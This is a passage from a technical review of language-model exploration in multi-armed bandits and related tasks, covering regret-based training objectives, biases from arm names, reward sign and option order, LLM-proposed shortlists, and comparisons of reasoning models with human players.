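The hasty player has lower mean regret until about round 410. Its median regret is lower at any length, so a plot of medians would never show the problem. Avoiding the failure reduces regret by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per round on average. This adds up to 2.5 over 50 rounds and 150 over 3,000, so training on short games does little to reward more exploration.

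### How a student of UCB became greedier than UCB

The imitation-trained 7B model was almost exactly as greedy as UCB, with 95.5% greedy choices compared with 95.4%. The agreement-trained model was greedier, at 97.0%. Its written reasoning helps explain the difference. In 98% of answers from the model trained on normally distributed rewards, it used the formula

$$\bar\mu(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a + 1)}{n_a}}.$$

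This bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it stays the same while the model isn't pulling that arm, whereas UCB's bonus keeps growing.

Suppose an arm has been pulled once, and its reward was 1 below the average of the leading arm, which has had nearly all the other pulls. The UCB teacher tries the arm again after about 125 rounds. With $C = 1$, the value in an example from the study, the learned formula gives the arm a fixed bonus of 0.83, which is less than the gap of 1, so the arm gets another pull only if the leader's average falls. Even an arm whose true average is 0.5 above the leader's gives a first reward this low about 7% of the time.

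The model often miscalculated the logarithm in its formula, and when it departed from the formula's choice, it picked the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.

Chen and colleagues trace this greediness to the agreement reward. As UCB becomes more certain, it increasingly picks the arm with the best average. In the first 50 rounds of its own games, it does so 83% of the time. A model that always picked that arm would therefore agree with UCB in 83% of those situations without exploring. UCB does all of its exploring in the other 17%, but the model earns no more credit for matching an exploratory choice than for matching a routine one.

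Poor arithmetic may have contributed. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct UCB formula but miscalculated its roots and logarithms. The researchers suggest that training then penalised the formula for bad choices that these errors had caused. A separate reward for correct calculation would test this explanation.

### A training loss made from regret

Instead of rewarding single choices, a trainer can use the regret of a whole game. Park and colleagues proposed this after finding loss sequences on which GPT-4 did badly. Their ideal objective is the model's regret on the worst possible sequence, but finding that sequence at every training step is usually impractical. They approximate it by generating $N$ random sequences and giving more weight to those with high regret:

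$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} h(R_j)\, f(R_j, k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(R_j, k)}\right].$$

Here $R_j$ is the model's regret on sequence $j$, and $h$ turns regret into a penalty, for example by squaring it. A possible weight is $f(R,k) = e^{kR}$. With $k = 1$, a sequence with a regret of 5 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a regret of 2. As $k$ and $N$ grow, the average approaches the penalty on the worst sequence.

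This regret-loss needs no labels of correct actions, because the program that generated the losses can compute regret from them and the model's probabilities. Expected loss also varies smoothly with those probabilities, so training can adjust the model's weights directly to reduce it.

Park and colleagues then proved that a very simple network trained this way can become a known algorithm. The network has one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of a prompt. It transforms each past loss vector, gives it a weight and adds up the results. At the optimum, every past round gets the same weight, so the output depends only on the total losses. If the losses of different actions are uncorrelated in training, the network's next policy is

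$$\pi_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\left(-\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_i\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant and Proj moves the result to the nearest allowed policy. This is follow-the-regularised-leader with a penalty on the squared length of the policy.

The theorem covers a narrower case than the general objective. It averages squared regret over single random sequences, so it doesn't emphasise the worst sequence. Policies are points in a ball instead of probabilities over actions. The proof identifies the best weights but doesn't show that training will find them.

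Small transformers trained with this training loss had about the same regret as GPT-4 and follow-the-regularised-leader on random losses. After the researchers added trends to the training data, the small models had lower regret than both when losses followed a linear trend. GPT-4 still had lower regret in repeated games. All these tests used full-information feedback, so they did not measure exploration.

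### Fine-tuning on a model's best runs

The same loss is hard to apply to a full language model, because the model gives its choice as text, which isn't a smooth function of the weights. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a simpler loop. The model plays the same problem several times, a program computes the regret of each attempt, and the model trains on the attempt with the lowest regret, including the reasoning it wrote. The updated model then repeats the process.

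The open-weight models Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B made ten attempts at each of 100 problems and went through three cycles. GPT-4o mini, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, made five attempts at each of 200 problems and went through five cycles. The problems for GPT-4o mini were short stories about decisions in fields such as healthcare and business, with rewards unrelated to the story. Training games had three actions and lasted 15 or 25 rounds.

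With full-information feedback, Gemma's average regret over 50 rounds fell from 28.5 to 12.1 on uniform losses and from 18.0 to 13.3 on periodic ones. On Gaussian losses the average hardly changed, but regret in the worst run fell from 137 to 93. GPT-4o mini improved on all three kinds of loss, but by smaller amounts.

The bandit evidence is weaker. Trained models had somewhat lower regret over longer games and with other reward distributions, and Gemma and Qwen3 also had fewer early suffix failures. But a test comparing the distributions of final regret gave p-values of 0.28 for Gemma, 0.28 for Qwen3 and 0.09 for GPT-4o mini, so chance could explain the differences. The clearest change in GPT-4o mini was that after training it explored first and then concentrated on fewer arms, whereas before training it spread its choices almost evenly throughout. The researchers also tested the trained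 GPT-4o mini with more actions and with stories written by a Gemini model.

Results were mixed when the arms' averages drifted over time. In 100-round games, suffix failures near the end fell from 32% to 18% with five arms but rose from 18% to 22% with three, although the worst three-arm run improved.

In an ordinary bandit, selecting runs by regret gives the same result as selecting them by reward, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Every run on the same problem has the same best arm, so the run with the lowest regret also has the highest total reward.

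Selecting the best attempt can also reward luck. A model that picks one of three arms at random at the start of each attempt and never switches has a 98% chance of picking the best arm in at least one of ten attempts. That attempt has no expected regret, so the program would usually select it, although it contains no exploration. A model trained on such attempts could learn to repeat its first choice, because the first choice was right in every example.

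The study's theorem doesn't rule out that models could learn to simply repeat their first choice under bandit feedback, because it covers only full-information feedback. It shows that training a simple attention network to copy the best action in hindsight can produce follow-the-regularised-leader. With full information, the history shows every action's reward, so the network can learn which rewards predict the best action. The reported bandit results show no sign that the models simply repeated their first choice, perhaps because they started out exploring and trained for only a few cycles.

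### From regret to swap regret

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the regret-loss in two ways. The first is to require the network to output probabilities over actions during training. The paper proves that the Hedge algorithm, with a step size of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, is then a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point need not be the best solution, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches it. In small experiments that began from random weights, however, the learned probabilities differed from those of a fitted Hedge by only 2.7 percentage points in total.

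The second extension replaces external regret with swap regret. It builds on a method by Blum and Mansour that runs one external-regret algorithm for each action. The algorithm for action $i$ proposes probabilities $p_i$ for what to play in place of $i$. The player then finds a policy $\pi$ that these replacements leave unchanged:

$$\pi = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i.$$

After the round, the algorithm for action $i$ receives the losses multiplied by $\pi_i$. Total swap regret is at most the sum of the algorithms' external regrets, so it grows sublinearly if each external regret does.

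Park and Ozdaglar built a network with one attention unit for each action and a final step that solves this equation. They trained it with squared swap regret as the loss and proved that the Blum–Mansour method is a stationary point of this loss. If every player in a repeated game used that method, their joint play would approach a correlated equilibrium.

In a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors, a player could gain 0.063 by replacing one action with another in the trained network's average play after 20 rounds, compared with 0.062 for the original method and 0.111 for random play. Without manual rescaling, the network's figure was 0.097. These experiments used small numerical networks with full-information feedback, so it remains open whether swap-regret training would help a language model.

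### What would make exploration last

The objectives differ in how much weight they give later rounds. The agreement reward depends only on the current choice. With raw and regret-shaped rewards, Chen and colleagues discounted rewards by 5% per round, so a reward 20 rounds later counted for 36% of its full value and one 50 rounds later for 8%. Selecting low-regret runs gives every round of the training game equal weight, but those games lasted at most 25 rounds.

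*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* supports the view that this time span matters. It argues that an agent trained only to maximise reward can learn to explore if its environments share a recurring structure, it has memory, and training can credit an early choice for much later rewards. The bandit games meet the first two conditions but only weakly meet the third, and training on longer games is expensive. Park and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on games of $T$ rounds costs about $0.5\,T^2$ dollars, which is roughly 300 dollars for 25 rounds and 45,000 dollars for 300 rounds.

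Penalizing squared regret could help without longer games. In the example above, at 300 rounds, the hasty player has lower mean regret than the careful one (18.6 versus 22.8). But its mean squared regret is higher (about 2,260 versus 520), because the rare loss of 150 dominates the average. At 50 rounds, the hasty player has lower mean squared regret too, so the penalty can't fully compensate for very short games.

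Chen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to surprising or informative rounds so that routine greedy choices don't dominate training. They also propose harder environments that require long-term planning. The environments need variety too. Chen and colleagues avoided training on bandits like the one from the GPT-4 study, where only the best arm has a success rate above 0.5. A model could learn to test arms one by one until it found one with a rate above 0.5, a shortcut that fails on other bandits.

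Chen and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and kept the one with the lowest regret, which can favour a hasty strategy even if a more careful version was available. Selecting for few suffix failures instead would require many more runs, because with 64 runs per model, a failure rate of 5% is hard to tell from one of 10%. Detecting that difference four times out of five takes about 430 runs of each model.

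## The names, order and reward scale of the options

Renaming the arms of a bandit can change how a language model plays, though it can't affect an algorithm such as UCB, which uses only numerical data. GPT-4 played differently when the prompt described advertisements instead of buttons, and the largest Gemma 2 model tried more arms when they were named with numbers instead of colours. In *Semantic Bandits*, David Austin, Kaheer Suleman and Jackie Cheung isolated this effect by changing the names of the arms while keeping the rewards fixed.

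### Helpful and misleading names

Each game had three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and lasted ten rounds. In the main results the rewards had no noise, so a single pull revealed an arm's value. The prompt, however, described rewards as random draws around an unknown average. The models saw a summarised history and could reason before choosing.

The names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", adjectives such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful", rank words such as "Highest Reward", or descriptions that require everyday knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer's fields. The best arm had the best-sounding name in the helpful version, and swapped names with the worst arm in the misleading version. The prompt presented the game as a plain bandit problem, a farm with three fields, or a shop recommending clothes. The order of the arms changed from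 run to run.

Austin and colleagues divide regret by the largest possible regret, which comes from choosing the worst arm every time:

$$\hat R = \frac{R(T)}{T\,(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})}.$$

Random choice scores 0.5 on average. UCB scores 0.15 because it tries each arm once and then stays with the best, losing 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500. A player can score below 0.15 only by skipping a bad arm without testing it, which takes luck or information from the arms' names.

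| Game and names | Qwen3-32B, helpful | Qwen3-32B, misleading | OLMo-3.1 32B, helpful | OLMo-3.1 32B, misleading | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, helpful | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bandit, random strings | 0.16 | – | 0.29 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Plain bandit, adjectives | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Plain bandit, rank words | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
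| Clothing, random strings | 0.16 | – | 0.47 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Clothing, rank words | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Clothing, real garments | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Random-string names have no helpful or misleading version, so each model has one score for them. With these names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini matched UCB. OLMo explored poorly even without meaningful names. Its score of 0.47 in the clothing game is close to what a player would get by picking an arm at random and never switching.

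In the plain bandit with helpful rank words, Qwen3-32B chose the best arm in every round and never tried another, so its perfect score is not evidence of exploration. With the rank words on the wrong arms, it tried only 1.7 arms on average and its regret rose to 0.79. OLMo chose the worst arm in every round of every run in the clothing game.

Gemini mostly ignored adjectives and lost much less from misleading rank words. Real garment names on the wrong arms still raised its regret to 0.56, slightly worse than random choice. Misleading rank words also hurt it more in larger games. With five arms in the plain bandit, they raised its regret to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three arms on average.

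The researchers limited the other two models to 150 tokens but let Gemini reason at any length, so we can't tell whether the model or the extra reasoning caused the difference. With ten runs per condition, gaps of a few hundredths mean little, but the rise from 0.16 to 0.79 is probably not due to chance.

### Rewards that contradict a name

An agent that pulls the misnamed "Highest Reward" arm gets 25, and nothing contradicts the name until it tries another arm.

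The value of testing the names depends on how much the agent trusts them. Suppose they are either all correct or swapped as in the experiment, and neighbouring arms differ in reward by 25. After the first pull, nine rounds remain. If the names are correct, pulling the "Intermediate Reward" arm once earns 25 less than repeating the first choice. If they are swapped, it earns 25 more and reveals the swap, so the agent can then earn 50 more than the first choice would give in each of the last eight rounds. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a swap is more than 25/(25 + 425), or about 6%. In a game of 100 rounds, the threshold would be about 0.5%.

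Staying with the arm named "Highest Reward" for ten rounds isn't absurd for an agent with good reason to trust the prompt. Trusting the names is much harder to defend once the rewards of two arms have contradicted them, as in a Gemini run that Austin and colleagues print. In that run, the customer lived in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 in two trials, and a midweight T-shirt had given 50 in four. Gemini had not yet tried the tank top, which would have given 75, and called it "objectively the worst choice" for the cold.

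With four rounds left, trying the tank top would have gained 100 if its reward was 75 and lost 25 if its reward was 25, so a 20% chance of success would have justified it. By then it was clear from the rewards that warmer clothes didn't earn more in this game. Gemini instead chose the T-shirt again and then went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that flannel suited the climate and might have a higher average reward than two trials suggested.

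A simple calculation shows how rewards should overrule a name. Suppose the name leads the agent to expect an average of $m$, and this expectation counts for as much as $k$ observed rewards. After $n$ real rewards with average $\bar x$, the estimate is

$$\frac{k\,m + n\,\bar x}{k + n}.$$

If the agent expects 75 from the flannel shirt and keeps getting 25, its estimate falls below the T-shirt's 50 once the number of rewards $n$ exceeds $k$. For normally distributed beliefs and rewards, $k$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the initial belief. In the study's noisiest games, where rewards had a standard deviation of 12.5, a belief based on the name would outweigh two rewards only if the agent had been sure of the arm's average to within about 9 points. No garment's name could justify that much certainty, because the prompt didn't include the scale of the rewards. An agent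 might still go back to the shirt to learn more about it, but it would have learned more from the tank top.

### Negative rewards and warnings

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which made the averages −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change the regret of any sequence of choices, but it made the models explore much more. With positive rewards, they tried two additions to the prompt. One warned that names may be misleading, and the other added "Make sure to explore" to this warning. The table shows normalised regret.

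| Model and names | Positive rewards | Negative rewards | Positive, with warning | Positive, with warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, misleading rank words, plain bandit | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, helpful rank words, plain bandit | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, misleading field names | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, misleading rank words, clothing | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
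| OLMo, random strings, farm | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Gemini, misleading garments | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The researchers forced the first choice and set its reward between −2 and 2 to separate the effect of the reward's sign from that of its size. Qwen3-32B and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms when this reward was negative. Gemini showed the effect only with real garments. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

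The researchers suggest that the models learned the usual scale of rewards from their training text. An agent that expects an untried arm to give a reward of about 0 would behave this way even if it placed no value on information, because untried arms would look better than an arm that gave −25 and worse than one that gave 25. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents sometimes produce the same behavior on purpose by starting every arm with an estimate that is too high. Subtracting a constant from all rewards might therefore be an easy way to make some models explore, but those models would also test bad arms that a helpful name would have let them skip.

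The warning alone worked well for Gemini but did little for OLMo, and Qwen3-32B's regret with misleading field names went up. Adding the instruction to explore brought regret close to UCB's in many cases, but the models then no longer had to decide for themselves whether to explore.

### The first option in the prompt

When options have random strings as names, a model may start with the first option. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* isolates this habit by offering two planets, X and Y, that each yield gold with probability 0.25. Haomiaomiao Wang and colleagues ran 200 games of 100 rounds (20,000 choices) for each of three models at each of four settings of output randomness. The models had to answer with a single letter.

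The models almost always started with planet X. At the least random setting, DeepSeek then chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of games, Gemini 2.5 did so in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. That planet was often Y. Gemini chose X 61% of the time on average, but the share had a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between games, close to the maximum of 50. In the human data that the researchers cite for comparison, the standard deviation was 18 points.

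Order therefore explains the first choice better than the final one. Suppose a player starts with X, switches after every failure until one planet gives a reward, and then never switches again. It would settle on X in 57% of games and switch after about 4% of its failures. Gemini switched after 3%. Such a player settles on whichever planet happens to reward it first, and starting with X gives X a small advantage.

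Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a learning model in which the player updates its estimates slowly but almost always picks the arm with the higher estimate. They capped the parameter for how consistently it picks that arm, and the fitted values are at the cap. Even at the cap, a player that values one arm at 0.25 and the other at 0 would pick the lower-valued arm 22% of the time, which is far more switching than they observed. A simple tendency to repeat the last choice, which their model leaves out, may fit better.

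Regret can't measure any of this, because both planets are equally rewarding and so every sequence of choices has zero regret. In the companion game, X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25. The models earned up to 74 of a possible 75 or so, but they always tried the better planet first. Putting it second would have made the test harder.

X was also always the first planet in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its letter. Other work suggests that both matter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a review of research on multiple-choice questions, cites evidence that the option letters are a main cause of such preferences. It also cites a conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), where models choose between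 two options, position mainly affects choices between options of nearly equal value. Using order to break a tie is harmless in a single choice, but in a bandit every arm starts out tied, and an early choice determines which rewards the player sees next.

### Choosing from data already gathered

Names can also carry real information, which may be a reason to use a language model. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, separately tested how well models use existing data and how well they propose options worth trying, the two parts of a bandit player's job. The final version, from 2026, includes OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

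In the simplest exploitation task, models saw past rewards for all five buttons and had to identify the one with the highest average. GPT-5-mini always answered correctly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories and small differences between the averages. This helps explain why GPT-4 had trouble with raw histories in full bandit games.

In the harder tasks, the best button depended on a list of numbers $z$ on a screen. Button $a$ had an average reward of

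$$\mu(z,a) = \langle z, \theta_a \rangle + \gamma_a,$$

where the weights $\theta_a$ and the constant $\gamma_a$ were hidden. The model saw earlier lists with the noisy rewards of every button and had to pick the best button for a new list. With two numbers and two buttons, the GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size. A linear regression, which fits exactly this kind of formula, served as the yardstick.

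Giving GPT-4 a Python interpreter raised its score above that of GPT-5.2, the largest GPT-5 model in the study. But it also raised the cost of the experiment from a few dollars to about 70 dollars, and the running time from under five minutes to over six hours, whereas regression takes seconds at most.

Harris and Slivkins also tried three ways to shorten the history. The first kept only the past rounds whose numbers were closest to the new round's numbers. The second grouped similar rounds into clusters and reported each button's average reward in each cluster. The third also formed clusters but kept only the nearest ones. With 4,000 past rounds, more than GPT-4 could read, these methods let it choose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time when it answered without written reasoning. With five numbers, five buttons and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o reached only about 60% with the best method, well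 below regression's accuracy.

Linear regression has an obvious advantage when rewards are linear, so the most informative comparison is a task in words with non-linear rewards. The model read about a room and chose among five actions, such as petting the animal or using the tool. Some rewards followed common sense: petting a bear gave almost no reward, and a key gave a high one if there was a chest on the table. Others were arbitrary, such as a green button that gave a high reward only in the morning. Linear regression chose correctly 70% of the time. Every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse, and GPT-4o with the Python interpreter did worst.

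The film data from BanditBench gave the same ranking. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.46 with the full history and 3.83 with the ten nearest past users, compared with 4.06 for regression. Meaningful descriptions didn't make up for the model's weaker use of the numbers.

### Proposing options worth trying

The language models did better when there were too many options to test them all. In these experiments, the model proposed a shortlist, and UCB1 then played 1,000 rounds with only those options.

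One task was to find films for a user among 1,682 titles. The models had no information about the user and were prompted for a varied list, regardless of popularity. The table shows the total reward over 1,000 rounds, averaged over 943 users.

| Source of the shortlist | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 672 | 678 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

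Even these small models clearly beat the baselines, presumably because their training data included text about which films people like. Neither baseline uses other users' ratings, which a real film service would have, so the table doesn't show that a language model is the best source of a shortlist.

In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and proposed titles. A title's reward was its similarity to the real one, as measured by a separate program. In the six fields in the main results, five proposals led to average rewards between 0.68 and 0.83. Titles that GPT-4o wrote knowing only the field earned 0.27 to 0.38, and relevant but varied titles that a search picked from other papers earned 0.39 to 0.52. A single proposal from GPT-4o already earned 0.63 to 0.81, so most of the advantage came from understanding the abstract rather than from having several titles to test.

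A shortlist also has a lasting cost if it leaves out the best option. If $\mu^*_S$ is the best average on shortlist $S$ and $R_S(T)$ is the regret compared with that option, total regret is

$$R(T) = T\,(\mu^* - \mu^*_S) + R_S(T).$$

UCB1 keeps the second term small, but the first grows linearly, and feedback about the listed options can't reduce it. Arumugam and Griffiths ran into this problem in a customer-service task. They had GPT-4o list the likely causes of a complaint, with a probability for each, as the starting belief for posterior sampling, but the list didn't include the true cause. Even so, none of the other language-model agents they tried did significantly better.

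### When to rely on a name

An option's name is reasonable evidence if similar names have gone with higher rewards in similar situations. Examples are a film's title and the description of a warm coat in a real shop. An agent can use this evidence and still choose coherently if it adjusts its trust in the name as it receives rewards. A preference for a name is a bias when the name has no connection to the rewards, like the letter X, or when the agent gives the name more weight than the rewards so far justify.

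The misleading games in *Semantic Bandits* are a worst case, because the swap exactly reverses the order of the arms. Incomplete starting beliefs can be much less harmful. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a bandit algorithm that sends each query to one of several language models and starts with estimates from past data. Its median regret was 78.2 without these estimates and 60.1 with estimates from a single set of general-knowledge questions, weighted like 100 observations. Starting estimates increased regret only when they reversed the models' true ranking.

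A program can also control how long such beliefs last. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), a language model predicts the rewards the unchosen arms would have given, and the algorithm gives these predictions less weight as real rewards accumulate. A badly framed prompt could still raise regret above that of the same algorithm without a language model.

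Uljad Berdica and colleagues propose a two-step test in *When Do We Need LLMs?*. The first step is to ask whether predicting the reward requires judging what a text means. If the reward depends only on numbers or fixed categories, a standard bandit algorithm should be enough. If the answer is unclear, the second step is to convert the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and run LinUCB on them. If LinUCB comes close to the language model's accuracy with fairly short embeddings, the language model isn't worth its cost.

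Their evidence supports the general idea. When rewards depended on features of a text, their best language-model agent had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. When rewards were a linear function of numbers, LinUCB had a regret of 36.6, compared with 190 for a language model choosing directly. When another language model set the rewards, the difference (35.6 versus 43.2) was small for an experiment with only five runs. On Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, algorithms using embeddings often matched or beat the language models, so text can be useful even if no language model makes the choices.

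## Reasoning models compared with people and with scripted search

Most of the models described so far chose an action immediately or after a short explanation. Reasoning models write much more before they act, which gives them a chance to notice an option they have neglected. In a short bandit task with fixed average rewards, they explored about as much as people do, and one of them far outperformed people in an open-ended game. In noisy tasks, however, reasoning has improved how models interpret evidence more than how they choose which evidence to collect.

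### Random and directed exploration

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of exploration, and people use both. In random exploration, choices vary unpredictably, so the player sometimes takes an option that looks worse. In directed exploration, the player picks an option because they know little about it. Epsilon-greedy exploration is random, and UCB's is directed.

In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds in people and in language models that played the same bandits. From the rewards seen so far, a standard Bayesian learning model computed an estimated value $Q_k$ for each arm $k$ and the uncertainty $S_k$ of that estimate. The researchers then fitted this formula to each player's choices:

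$$P(a_t = k) \propto \exp\bigl\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(a_{t-1} = k)\,]\bigr\}.$$

A low $\beta$ means more random choices. The parameter $\varphi$ measures directed exploration and is positive if uncertainty makes an arm more attractive. The parameter $\rho$ measures the tendency to repeat the last choice.

Suppose one arm has an estimated value of 60 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 55 with an uncertainty of 8. With $\beta = 0.2$ and no tendency to repeat, a player with $\varphi = 0$ picks the first arm 73% of the time. With $\varphi = 1$ this falls to 45%, and with $\varphi = -0.5$ it rises to 83%.

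The first task had two arms with fixed averages and lasted ten rounds. Each language model had a reasoning counterpart: GPT-4o mini had o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 had DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a model that the paper lists as Gemini 1.5 Flash. That may be a labelling error, since Gemini 1.5 Flash wasn't a reasoning model.

The basic models chose about as randomly as the 45 people in the comparison data but showed less directed exploration. Reasoning raised directed exploration to about the human level, and above it for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. This made little difference to regret, because the arms' averages differ so much that one pull of each identifies the better arm about 90% of the time. The gaps in regret between players were equivalent to roughly one wrong choice.

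### When the rewards change

The second task had four arms and lasted 300 rounds. The arms' average rewards started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted randomly with a pull towards 50. Their expected distance from 50 halves about every 42 rounds, so an arm that starts at 80 should fall to about 65 in that time. Because the averages change, a player has to keep rechecking arms it abandoned long ago.

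In this task, all the models chose more randomly than the 31 people. Reasoning raised $\varphi$, but $\varphi$ stayed negative for every model, so the models tended to avoid the arms they knew least about. Habit may explain part of this, because the formula accounts only for repeating the previous choice. A model that returns to an arm it favoured several rounds ago can therefore appear to be avoiding uncertainty.

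The models chose the best-looking arm most often around round 50, then their rate fluctuated widely. People's rate stayed fairly steady. UCB had a similar early peak, probably because it treats each arm's average reward as fixed.

Zhang and colleagues measured a form of dynamic regret and found that people had the lowest. Reasoning substantially lowered the models' regret. With it, Gemini and DeepSeek came close to people and had lower regret than the standard algorithms, which aren't designed for drifting rewards.

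### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well players collect evidence and how well they draw conclusions from it. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, in some of which up to three buttons are unavailable, and then names the biased one. Only this final answer counts, so the presses only gather information.

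One red result raises a button's probability of being the biased one from 25% to 37.5%, and one green result lowers it to about 6%. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be biased. Returning to the leading candidate is therefore correct here, although in a bandit it can be a sign of greedy play. A player who plays perfectly identifies the biased button 67.8% of the time.

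The researchers used Bayes' rule to draw a conclusion from each player's presses. The sampling loss is how far that result fell short of perfect play, and the inference loss is the further drop when the player's own conclusion is used instead. People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini.

In the eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, the extra reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points and sampling loss by 3.0. Several models then matched or beat people at inference, but every model had a higher sampling loss than people. More tokens alone would probably not close this gap, because the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b already used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for sampling, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for its final answer.

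Sampling losses also varied less between models, so there may have been less to gain. However, extended reasoning changed GPT-5's sampling a great deal. With little reasoning, it pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, but with extended reasoning, the button it pressed late in a 15-round game had a 61% probability of being the biased one, given the results so far.

### Combining elements

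Exploration takes more than curiosity when there are too many options to try. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson used Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine two elements to make new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The same pair always gives the same result, so repeating an attempt reveals nothing new.

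In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35 and Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177. Part of its lead may come from memory, since players have published the game's recipes online.

Pan and colleagues then examined which elements each player chose. A player might pick an element because they have rarely used it (uncertainty) or because it is likely to lead to many further discoveries (empowerment). For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Ordinary models relied mainly on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. A higher temperature made the ordinary models try more new pairs, but most of these produced nothing.

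The paper's title refers to an analysis of Llama 3.1 70B. The internal signals most closely related to its choices and to uncertainty were in layers 1 and 2, while the strongest signal for empowerment was in layer 72. The researchers infer that the model settles on a choice before it processes empowerment. But a signal in layer 1 can predict the choice even if the model hasn't decided by then. When the researchers switched off the empowerment signal in layer 72, the model relied on empowerment even less, so its choice can't have been final before that layer.

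### Delegating to one of two peers

Little Alchemy has no noise, so a bad result is never due to bad luck. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues had models delegate simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored.

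Across 30 runs each, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to use the better peer either almost always or almost never. In a typical run, UCB used the better peer most of the time.

A model can end up with the worse peer without making a mistake, because the two peers differ little in accuracy. If each answered 25 questions, the worse one would have at least as many correct answers about 28% of the time. Settling on one peer within the first few rounds, as the models often did, is a clearer mistake. Never using the better peer lowers the number of correct answers over 50 rounds by 5 on average. In another version, one peer was right 50% of the time and the other 10%, and Qwen often gave nearly all the questions to the worse one, which lowers the number by up to 20 on average.

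GPT-5, the only reasoning model of the three, explored somewhat more than the others but still often settled on one peer. It ran at its default settings with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the result doesn't show what longer reasoning would achieve.

### Intending to explore

Researchers can check a reasoning model's text against its choices. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Mattias Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments from seven published datasets. The options included combinations of ingredients for a chemical reaction and mutations of a protein. The models proposed ten batches of 3 to 10 experiments, and a program looked up the results.

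Because 92% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned exploring, the researchers had another language model rate the intent to explore in each trace from 0 to 1. The ratings did not correlate with how rare the chosen experiments were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. Models also chose experiments closer to past ones when reasoning was switched on than when it was off.

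Akke and colleagues attribute this to "context-stickiness", a tendency to build on the candidates already listed in the prompt. To test this explanation, they gave the models a statistical tool that estimated each candidate's value and uncertainty. With the tool, the models chose more uncertain candidates, and stronger intent to explore was now associated with more novel choices. When they also removed the past results from the prompt, the models chose candidates about as uncertain as those chosen by Thompson sampling. Simply instructing the models to explore had no effect.

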